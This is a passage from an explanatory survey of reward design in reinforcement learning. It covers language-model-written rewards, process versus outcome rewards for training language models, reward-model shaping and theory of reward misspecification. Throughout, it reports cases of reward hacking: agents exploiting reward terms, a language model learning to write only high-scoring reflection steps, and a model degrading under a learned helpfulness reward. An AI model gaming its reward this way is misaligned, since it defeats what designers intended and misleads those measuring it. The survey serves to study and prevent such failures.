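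$$P = \langle \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{L}, \mathcal{S} \rangle, \qquad R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} S\big(L(E,R),\, I\big)$$

The five sets contain the possible instructions, environments, reward functions, learning algorithms and score functions. For a given instruction $I$ and environment $E$, algorithm $L$ trains a policy on reward $R$, and $S$ scores how well that policy follows the instruction. This is Sorg's optimal reward problem with $S$ in place of the designer's objective. The designer now writes a sentence instead of the formula Sorg required, but something still has to compute $S$, and in RDA a vision-language model does so.

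The model first splits the instruction into subtasks, seven in the package example, and writes rewards with a term for each. After training, the software records $K$ episodes per agent. For each of the $J$ subtasks in each episode, the model gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1 and a reason. The software keeps the reward whose agent has the highest average:

$$\bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{KJ} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{n,k,j}$$

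Here $n$ is the number of the candidate. The model then uses the reasons to revise the subtasks and the code.

In one round, the robot pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. The model gave 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so the robot got no reward for pushing unless both hands touched the box. The agent was fully successful within two rounds, but its alignment, a rating of how well it followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds.

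| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The results cover 12 tabletop and four humanoid tasks, with three runs per task. Most of the improvement seems to come from the video analysis. On one task from each group, adding it to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

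The alignment ratings came from GPT-4.1 rather than people. RDA had selected its rewards using the judgments of GPT-5, a model from the same company, and both models may miss the same faults. Throwing a package instead of pushing it is easy to see on video, so RDA's gain over Eureka in that case is probably real. The ratings are weaker evidence for qualities that video doesn't show, such as how hard a robot presses.

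### Why generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined rewards that a language model wrote in a single attempt, mostly for small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Two faults recurred. Some rewards used the environment's interface incorrectly, for example by using the wrong number for an action. Others gave a small bonus at every step, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One such reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

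Repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, as they did for the shuttling agent in the corridor, because reaching the goal ends the episode, and the bonuses with it. If the goal gives a reward of 1, every step gives 0.02 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that never reaches the goal gets a higher return after about 90 steps than one that reaches it in 20. A single bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key can't accumulate like this, but unlike potential-based shaping, it can still change which policy is best.

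To repair faulty rewards, Wang and colleagues train an agent for 500 episodes and compare its average reward with its success rate. If the reward is above 0.5 and the success rate below 20%, the software warns the language model of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. The language model can revise the reward up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs:

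| Task | No extra reward | One attempt | After repairs | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Repairs helped a great deal in the first two tasks, but in the last two the agents did best with no extra reward.

Further tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis accounts for only part of the improvement. The prompt for repairs also contained more guidance than the prompt for a single attempt. When both prompts included a full description of the interface and the same list of common mistakes, repairs changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points across three language models and two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple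 comparisons. A simpler search did about as well on the same budget. It wrote two candidates, revised the better one twice without any diagnosis, and kept the best version.

The warnings can also make the reward worse. For simulated running robots, the environment had no definition of success and always recorded success as zero. Every reward that worked well therefore triggered the hacking warning, and the language model removed useful terms.

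Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, measured how often generated rewards failed at each of a reward's two jobs. They looked at 20 manipulation tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, using two search methods, Eureka and URDP. URDP adds a statistical search for the reward's numerical weights.

| Method | No useful learning signal | Exploited by the agent |
|---|---|---|
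| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In the first group, both reward and success stayed near zero throughout training. In the second, the agent earned a high reward but failed the task. For example, one reward included a term for how far a pair of scissors was open, and the agent collected that part of the reward by holding the scissors slightly open. The two groups can't overlap, so in total 31.6% of Eureka's rewards and 17.3% of URDP's failed in one of these two ways.

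Yang and colleagues tested competitors to their own method, for which they give no such figures. URDP also appears to be earlier work by two of the same researchers. Yang and colleagues report percentages without the number of rewards they are based on, so it is hard to judge how precise the figures are.

These are shares of all the rewards the methods generated. A search with a reliable success check would discard both kinds, so the designer would lose only the training runs spent on them. An exploited reward does more harm when the check can also be exploited, because the search may then keep that reward.

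### Comparing the search methods

The methods are hard to compare from their own papers, which use different language models, tasks and learning algorithms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested six of them under common conditions, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the six ran for five rounds, with eight candidate rewards in each round.

| Method | How it searches | Agents trained per search |
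|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the single best reward | 40 |
| REvolve | Changes and combines rewards within separate populations | 40 |
| RF-Agent | Follows a tree of revisions and can return to earlier branches | 40 |
| R* | Moves terms from one reward to another and refits the numbers | 40 |
| RDA | Revises the reward whose agent scored best on video | 40 |
| CARD | Revises one reward at a time | 4 |

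REvolve had the best average on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA had the best on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat another. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect from its much smaller budget.

Of 30 design choices that the study tested separately, only four clearly helped: giving the language model a summary of the results, letting it see the last four exchanges, scoring candidates by task success, and evaluating each agent at the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward. With 16 candidates in total, dividing them among more or fewer rounds made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback helped there.

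Revising the rewards improved the agents but did not make the rewards more like the benchmark's own. On the robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance between the generated rewards and the benchmark's fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The distance was also almost uncorrelated with the agents' performance, unlike in the experiments by Gleave and colleagues. These results fit Sorg's finding that the best reward for a learner need not resemble the objective, but they also mean that an agent's high score is no evidence that the reward describes the intended behaviour.

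Two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of the behaviour. They judged that the task was largely completed in 75 clips, but that the movement was clearly unnatural in 11 of those (15%). On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two hand-written controllers, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, which most of the methods had used to choose between candidates. In another task, a robot arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

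Replacing the benchmark score with a vision-language model doesn't solve this. The model's ratings differed most from the benchmark scores on the most successful agents, by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's ratings differed by about 0.23 at every level of success. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less useful feedback as the agents improve. The study had only two raters, both familiar with the tasks, so it can show that high scores and strange behaviour occur together, but its percentages may not hold elsewhere.

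### The cost of the discarded agents

In that study, a search for a robot-arm reward trained 40 agents for a million steps each, so reporting only the final agent's training time leaves out 39 million of the 40 million steps. On the humanoid tasks, a search took about 24 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor. Each search also used about 1.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The search needs no human labels if the benchmark can detect success, so it saves people's time but uses more environment steps.

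Whether the search is sample-efficient depends on how many agents will use the reward. Suppose an agent needs one million steps with the new reward and five million with a plain one. For a single agent, the search and training together take eight times as many steps as training with the plain reward. For ten agents, the totals are 49 million with the search and 50 million without it, so the search saves only one million steps. This assumes that the reward works equally well for all ten agents. That is doubtful if they use different learning algorithms, since Booth and colleagues found that rewards suited to one algorithm often do badly with another.

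Searching for a better reward can be worth the extra episodes when the plain reward barely trains an agent. Wang and colleagues gave the other agents as many episodes as the repaired rewards had used in total, including the test runs. In DoorKey, agents with no extra reward succeeded 4.7% of the time after 4,500 episodes, compared with 97.6% for the repaired rewards. But on Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents trained on the standard reward reached a return of 882 with 1,600 episodes in total, while those whose training included the search reached 525. The standard reward was already dense, and the episodes used for repairs would have been more useful as ordinary training.

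Yang and colleagues try to avoid a new search for each task. They train agents on many rewards for 14 tasks and estimate which reward terms cause success. A language model uses these estimates to write rewards for new tasks without feedback. On six new tasks, the agents succeeded 85% of the time on average, about as often as with URDP's repeated search. But the preparation took 4,200 training runs, 30 sets of weights for each of 140 reward functions. The new method saves the four further rounds of 16 candidates that Eureka needed per task, or 64 runs. If all runs are equally long, these savings exceed the preparation only after 66 new tasks. Yang and colleagues report the preparation runs separately from their main comparison, which counts only the search rounds for the new task.

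Improving the search procedure takes additional computation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* combined simple design choices into a new version of RDA that outperformed the original. Finding the combination meant testing 24 configurations on four tasks, which took roughly seven billion environment steps by the study's figures.

Another way to save steps is to reject bad candidates before training. CARD checks whether a new reward ranks stored successes above failures, as a designer can do by hand. This only helps if the comparison is hard enough. The researchers who tested those 24 configurations also tried checking that each reward gave an expert more than an agent acting at random, and this rejected none of about 600 candidates. Yang and colleagues used harder pairs, drawn from 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks by people steering a real robot. Rewards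 written with their causal information ranked the success higher in 96% of pairs, while those written without it did so in 54%, barely better than chance. Collecting the 150 recordings takes human time but no training runs.

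## Rewarding steps or only outcomes when training language models

A language model can also be the agent. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action adds a token or a whole line of reasoning, and the policy is the model's set of probabilities for what comes next. An episode is one complete answer, so researchers count experience in answers instead of environment steps.

When a maths problem has a known solution, a few lines of code can check the model's final answer. An outcome reward depends only on that answer, and is typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward scores each intermediate step.

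### Scoring answers against each other

A common algorithm for training on outcomes is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no value network. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the checker gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm scores the answers against each other:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in an answer receives that answer's score. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers score 1.73 and the wrong ones score −0.58.

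If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens with probability $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the same share of groups gives no signal because all eight answers are right. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than one group in 100 gives no signal. Larger groups don't reduce the number of answers needed per success. At the 1% rate, the model has to write about 100 answers per success whatever the group size, and 53% of groups of 64 still contain no success.

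Potential-based shaping can't provide a learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because it adds the same constant to the total reward of every answer to a prompt, and subtracting the group mean removes it. An extra reward can produce a signal in such a group only if it gives some wrong answers a higher total than others, or if the algorithm credits steps separately. In either case, the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

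### Where step rewards come from

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model takes the problem and the whole answer as input and predicts the probability that the final result is correct. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, given the steps before it.

The most direct way to train a process reward model is to have people grade each step, which is slow and, in mathematics, requires expertise. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method that requires less human work. It cuts an answer off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and scores the step by the fraction of these continuations that reach the right result. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. At eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step answer takes 80 continuations and no human labels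 beyond the known result.

The two methods measure different things. Sampling gives a high score to a wrong step if the model usually recovers from it, and a low score to a correct step that leads towards a method too hard for the model. In a few fields, a program can check the steps directly, as proof checkers do in formal mathematics.

### Early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people look for flawed steps in solutions whose final answer was right. Such steps matter for fidelity, for instance when a pupil is meant to learn from the solution.

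Apart from five worked examples in its prompt, one model learned only from final answers. It wrote many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. Other models started by imitating about 7,000 human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision. To answer a test problem, each model wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | How the model chose its answer | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
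|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

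Supervising only the final answer gave nearly the same accuracy as supervising each step, with far fewer labels, but more of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning. An outcome reward model removed much of this difference, and its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this agreement may be specific to the dataset. Their process reward model was trained on labels for only 1,560 solutions, and the figures for flawed reasoning are noisy. The 3.4% in the table could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

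Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, with either step labels or outcome labels, and process supervision did significantly better at every amount of data. A larger reward model, rather than human labellers, supplied the labels. The experiment tested how well reward models pick out good solutions, so it doesn't show what happens when a language model is trained on their rewards.

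Process reward models also have trouble with unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing ones typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and the competition problem set MATH. Language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

### DeepSeek's case against learned step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GRPO and no reward model at all. Simple rules checked whether the answer was right and whether it had the required format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them:

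- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model complicates the whole procedure.

One company's experience is not enough to justify "inevitably", but the concern is reasonable. A process reward model scores every step of every answer, so the language model has many more chances to find a scoring error than it would if only the final result were checked.

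Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with these simple rules took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours, or some 100,000 processor-hours. The designers also wanted readable reasoning, but the rules did not reward it, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

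*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DeepSeek also used learned reward models in the last stage of training, to score helpfulness and safety, which no rule can check. DeepSeek's own report describes reward hacking with the helpfulness model, where training towards higher scores could make the language model worse at complex reasoning.

### Rewarding progress and penalising the worst step

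In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step reward should measure how much a step improves the chance of a right answer, whether or not the step is correct. Suppose a step in one unfinished solution lowers the chance of success from 55% to 50%, while a step in another raises it from 5% to 25%. A reward equal to the chance of success after the step favours the first step, even though it did harm. A reward for progress gives the first step −0.05 and the second +0.20.

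Progress depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a separate policy $\mu$ for this, which they call the prover:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the prover's success rate from the text so far, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is its success rate after step $a$. If the prover were the model being trained, the average update would point in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone, because policy-gradient algorithms already compute how much each action improves the model's chance of success.

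A prover that nearly always or nearly never succeeds can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the model $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is right, which raises a success rate of $p$ to $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows what happens to a step that doubles the model's own success rate from 5% to 10%:

| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Progress reward |
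|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Best of 4 | 19% | 34% | 0.16 |
| Best of 100 | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 0.006 |

In the experiments, a moderate number of attempts worked best. Some provers weaker than the model also helped it, as long as they succeeded more often from good steps than from bad ones.

A network learns to predict the prover's progress, and training credits each step with the model's own chance of success plus a multiple of that prediction. Each step receives only its own progress. Adding the progress of all later steps would reduce the sum to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step, and on average the model would again learn only from outcomes. Leaving out the later terms therefore provides the extra signal, but it also gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The added term partly trains the model to solve problems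 as the prover would, so Setlur and colleagues keep the outcome reward alongside it.

They report that, for models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, training with progress rewards needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with an outcome reward model, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier process rewards built from sampled continuations had improved accuracy by only 1–2%. The progress predictor needs its own training data, which consists of sampled solutions and continuations from the prover.

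*Stop Summation* (2025) deals with a different fault, the practice of adding up step rewards. In one training run, a process reward model gave high scores to steps of general reflection, and the language model learned to write only such steps without solving the problem. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest score among the current and later steps:

$$G_t = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n)$$

Suppose each reflection scores 0.8 and each of four correct solution steps scores 0.9. If the reward is the sum of the scores, ten reflections earn 8.0 and the solution earns 3.6. If the reward is the minimum score, the reflections earn 0.8 and the solution earns 0.9, so adding steps no longer raises the reward. But an answer made only of reflections still earns more than an honest attempt with one step at 0.5, so a check of the final answer is still necessary to catch evasion.

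Other researchers have returned to learned judges for dense feedback. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) computes fine-grained scores from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible grade, and reports better sample efficiency in robotics and mathematical reasoning.

### Partial credit for software repair

In software repair, a model may take many actions before any test passes. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public code. The model ran commands in an isolated copy of each project and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed at the end and 0 otherwise.

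The first run collapsed within 30 training steps. Nearly every group contained only failures, and by the end the model was writing outputs of about four tokens. Verma changed the set-up over five more runs. The fourth of the six runs added partial credit for actions such as editing files and running tests. Failed attempts in the same group now received different rewards, which gave the algorithm something to learn from, and the reward signal was stable for the first time.

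In the last run, training stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model did not get better at fixing bugs. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. If that rate were the same for every bug, 66% of groups of eight attempts would contain none that passed a test. Verma concludes that partial credit provided a signal but rewarded activity instead of repair, since a model can edit files and run tests without getting closer to a fix.

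The figures support only part of this conclusion. A model that was learning to collect points for activity should have earned more reward over time, but the average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. The run shows that partial credit did not lead to repairs, but not that the model became more active. The fourth run also changed how the algorithm averages its loss, so partial credit may not be the only reason for the stability.

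Verma also blames the size of the model and the small number of bugs. Reinforcement learning makes a model's occasional successes more frequent, and this model had very few. He proposes on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model supplies target probabilities for every token of the weaker model's own attempts. This gives a dense signal even when every attempt fails, but it requires a teacher that can do the task. He tested the procedure only on GSM8K, where the gain of about one percentage point was not statistically significant.

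### Step feedback from a proof checker

When a program computes the process reward, there is no learned judge to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this case for programs in general. It argues that process reward models brought back the weaknesses that outcome checks had removed, and proposes checking each step against its declared input and output types.

Formal mathematics has much stricter checks. The proof assistant Lean is a program that verifies proofs written in its own language as a series of steps called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean to reward both whole proofs and single tactics. In an accepted proof, every tactic receives 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error receives −0.05. The faulty tactic and all later ones receive −0.1, because whatever follows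 an error builds on an invalid proof.

The algorithm takes each tactic's reward and subtracts the share of the group's proofs that Lean accepted. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO score, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. If Lean accepts two of eight proofs, the share is 0.25 and a rejected proof has an ordinary score of −0.58. The first token of a valid tactic in that proof then scores $-0.58 - 0.05 - 0.25 = -0.88$, and the first token of a faulty tactic scores −0.93. If all eight proofs fail, the ordinary scores are zero, but the first tokens of valid and faulty tactics still score −0.05 and −0.1 respectively, so the model can learn from the failed group which tactics to avoid.

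In this scheme, valid steps in a failed proof are still penalized, so a model can't gain reward by stringing together valid but pointless tactics. Under Verma's partial credit, it could gain reward just by running commands. Average proof length stayed stable during training.

The table gives the percentage of theorems that two models proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

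| Model and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Whole proofs only | Whole proofs and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Final accuracy improves only slightly, and STP-Lean does not improve on ProofNet. Kim and Yun do not report how many fewer attempts training needed. The step feedback requires almost no extra computation, since Lean has to check the proofs anyway. They did not compare this feedback with a learned process reward model, and no large set of labelled Lean steps exists to train one.

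A sound checker prevents one kind of reward hacking, because the model can't earn credit for an invalid step by making it look convincing. But Lean also accepts valid tactics that don't help the proof, and the reward is −0.05 whether the tactic was a key lemma or an unnecessary step. When Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean on tactic rewards alone, it proved 56.8% of MiniF2F and 17.9% of ProofNet, less than with both rewards. They attribute this to the lack of an overall objective.

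Fidelity also depends on the theorem given to Lean. Someone has to translate the problem into Lean's language, and if the translation contains contradictory assumptions, a valid proof shows nothing about the original problem. Outside formal mathematics, checkers are usually much weaker. A software project's tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test, so passing them doesn't guarantee a correct repair.

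### Reshaping the scores of a reward model

For tasks such as giving helpful advice, no program can check the result, so the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. This model gives a single score at the end of each answer. Several methods change this score before the language model learns from it.

Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the reward model's score among the answer's tokens in proportion to attention weights. The reward model already computes these weights, which determine how strongly each token influences its internal calculations. If the score is 2 and three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, they receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. The total is still 2, so without discounting, the ranking of policies stays the same. Chan and colleagues show that their method is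 a form of potential-based shaping, and report faster and more stable learning. The method inherits every fault of the reward model, and it can't help an algorithm that uses only each answer's total.

Bounding the score is meant to limit the damage from those faults. Fu and colleagues argued in 2025 that a reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, and used a sigmoid curve, which turns raw scores of 0, 2, 4 and 10 into 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00. An answer that exploits a flaw to score 10 therefore gains almost nothing over one that scores 4. The curve keeps individual answers in the same order but can change the order of policies. A policy that always scores 3 has a lower raw average than one that scores 0 half the time and 10 the other half, but a higher average after bounding (0.95 versus 0.75). The curve also discards real differences between good and excellent answers.

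Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which bounded reward is best. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps the text fluent but also preserves the model's biases. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the probability of answer $y$ after training is proportional to

$$\rho_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

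where $\rho_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its original probability. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ and these values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead, it does so 69% of the time, and the average value to the user rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

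They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer picks the reward first, anticipating how the language model will then maximise it under the penalty. If rewards must lie between 0 and $B$, the best choice gives $B$ to every answer whose value exceeds a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the resulting policy's average value, which is 1.69 in the example. In practice, their software estimates a threshold for each prompt from ten sampled answers and uses a smooth curve instead of a sharp step. As in Sorg's experiments, the best reward differs from the objective because the agent is limited, here by the penalty for departing from the original model.

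Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the method only on steering a model while it writes, without changing its weights. It raised the average reward in every setting, across two sets of prompts and two models, for example from 2.97 to 3.29. The same reward model steered the writing and scored the answers, so we can't tell from the scores whether the answers exploited its faults. No people judged the answers, but GPT-4 compared them with those from ordinary steering on 300 prompts per setting, and rated them better or equally good 66.8% of the time. Because that figure includes ties, the new method won more often than it lost only if fewer than about 34% of the comparisons were ties.

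Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a small network to add a correction to the reward model's score. The network learns from preferred and rejected answers on 64 kinds of task before the main training begins. Chu claims that the correction leaves the best policy unchanged, because it is a sum of changes in a potential $\varphi$ over the tokens. Without discounting, that sum is

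$$\varphi(\text{prompt and finished answer}) - \varphi(\text{prompt})$$

The shaping theorem requires the potential of the finished answer to be zero. Here the potential differs between answers, so it can change which answer is best. Any correction can be written in this form with a suitable choice of $\varphi$. Under GRPO, the method can have an effect only where the theorem's guarantee fails, and in practice the network acts as a second reward model.

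Chu reports that training reached 90% of its final reward within 150 steps, compared with 250 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The two runs maximised different rewards, so this doesn't show that the model improved faster by a common standard. Compared with plain GRPO, the correction raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4-Turbo, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on MATH from 44.5% to 53.4%. The MATH result is better evidence because the problems have known answers, although it comes from three runs on a single base model.

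## Detecting during training that reward and intention have parted

A reward can rank every trajectory in the designer's tests correctly and still fail halfway through training, because by then the agent behaves in ways that none of those trajectories showed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator, where a learned policy controls a car merging onto a highway among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards the average speed of all the cars. When people drive, high speeds and short commutes go together, so this reward would probably pass a test on recordings of human driving. Small policy networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car were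 stuck.

Researchers call the training reward the proxy, and the reward that would express the designer's intention the true reward. In their experiments they know both, and they use the true reward as the task measure.

### Stronger agents and sudden shifts

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulators: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained agents whose networks varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks got less true reward under five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, as it did on the ramp, so a designer extrapolating from the small networks would not have expected a problem.

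The researchers wrote the proxies to be flawed, so five in nine does not estimate how often rewards fail. One of the five is also debatable. The larger insulin agents did lower the patient's health risk, and the true reward fell only because it measured the cost of treatment. Extra capability helped in a version of Riverraid that rewarded surviving without shooting, where larger networks survived longer and also scored more points.

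In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated across episodes of the fully trained agent, including some where the true reward had fallen. This correlation compares episodes of the same policy, so it can stay high while the policy as a whole gets worse.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could choose a proxy that makes such failures impossible. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

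$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns under the two functions. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen looks safe, because it never ranks any two of the eight possible sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

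But a learning agent acts partly at random, which removes the protection. Suppose one robot cleans the attic on 60% of days and otherwise does nothing, while another cleans the kitchen every day. Under the second proxy, the first robot earns 0.6 and the other earns 0, although they are worth 0.6 and 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same return. A return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the weights set by the reward function. Starting from a policy that tries every action, the agent can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless one of the two conditions holds, some small shift raises one return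 and lowers the other. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because small shifts are still possible. But for any finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Its strict definition counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves elaborate behaviour with a low proxy reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. But apart from changes such as potential-based shaping, which keep the whole ranking, a designer can't make a simplified reward safe by choosing its form well. Whether the conflict matters depends on which policies training reaches.

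### Why the true return rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use geometry to explain when training on a proxy reward comes into conflict with the intended goal. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward until it hits a face, then along the face in whatever direction still raises that reward.

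Suppose a cleaning robot divides its time between floors, shelves and standing idle. The owner values a full day of floors at 1 and a full day of shelves at 2, but the proxy has these numbers the wrong way round. The robot starts by choosing at random:

| Stage of training | Floors | Shelves | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No idle time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
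| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the robot can raise the proxy return fastest by spending its idle time on the floors, which the owner also wants. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the return further only by taking time from the shelves.

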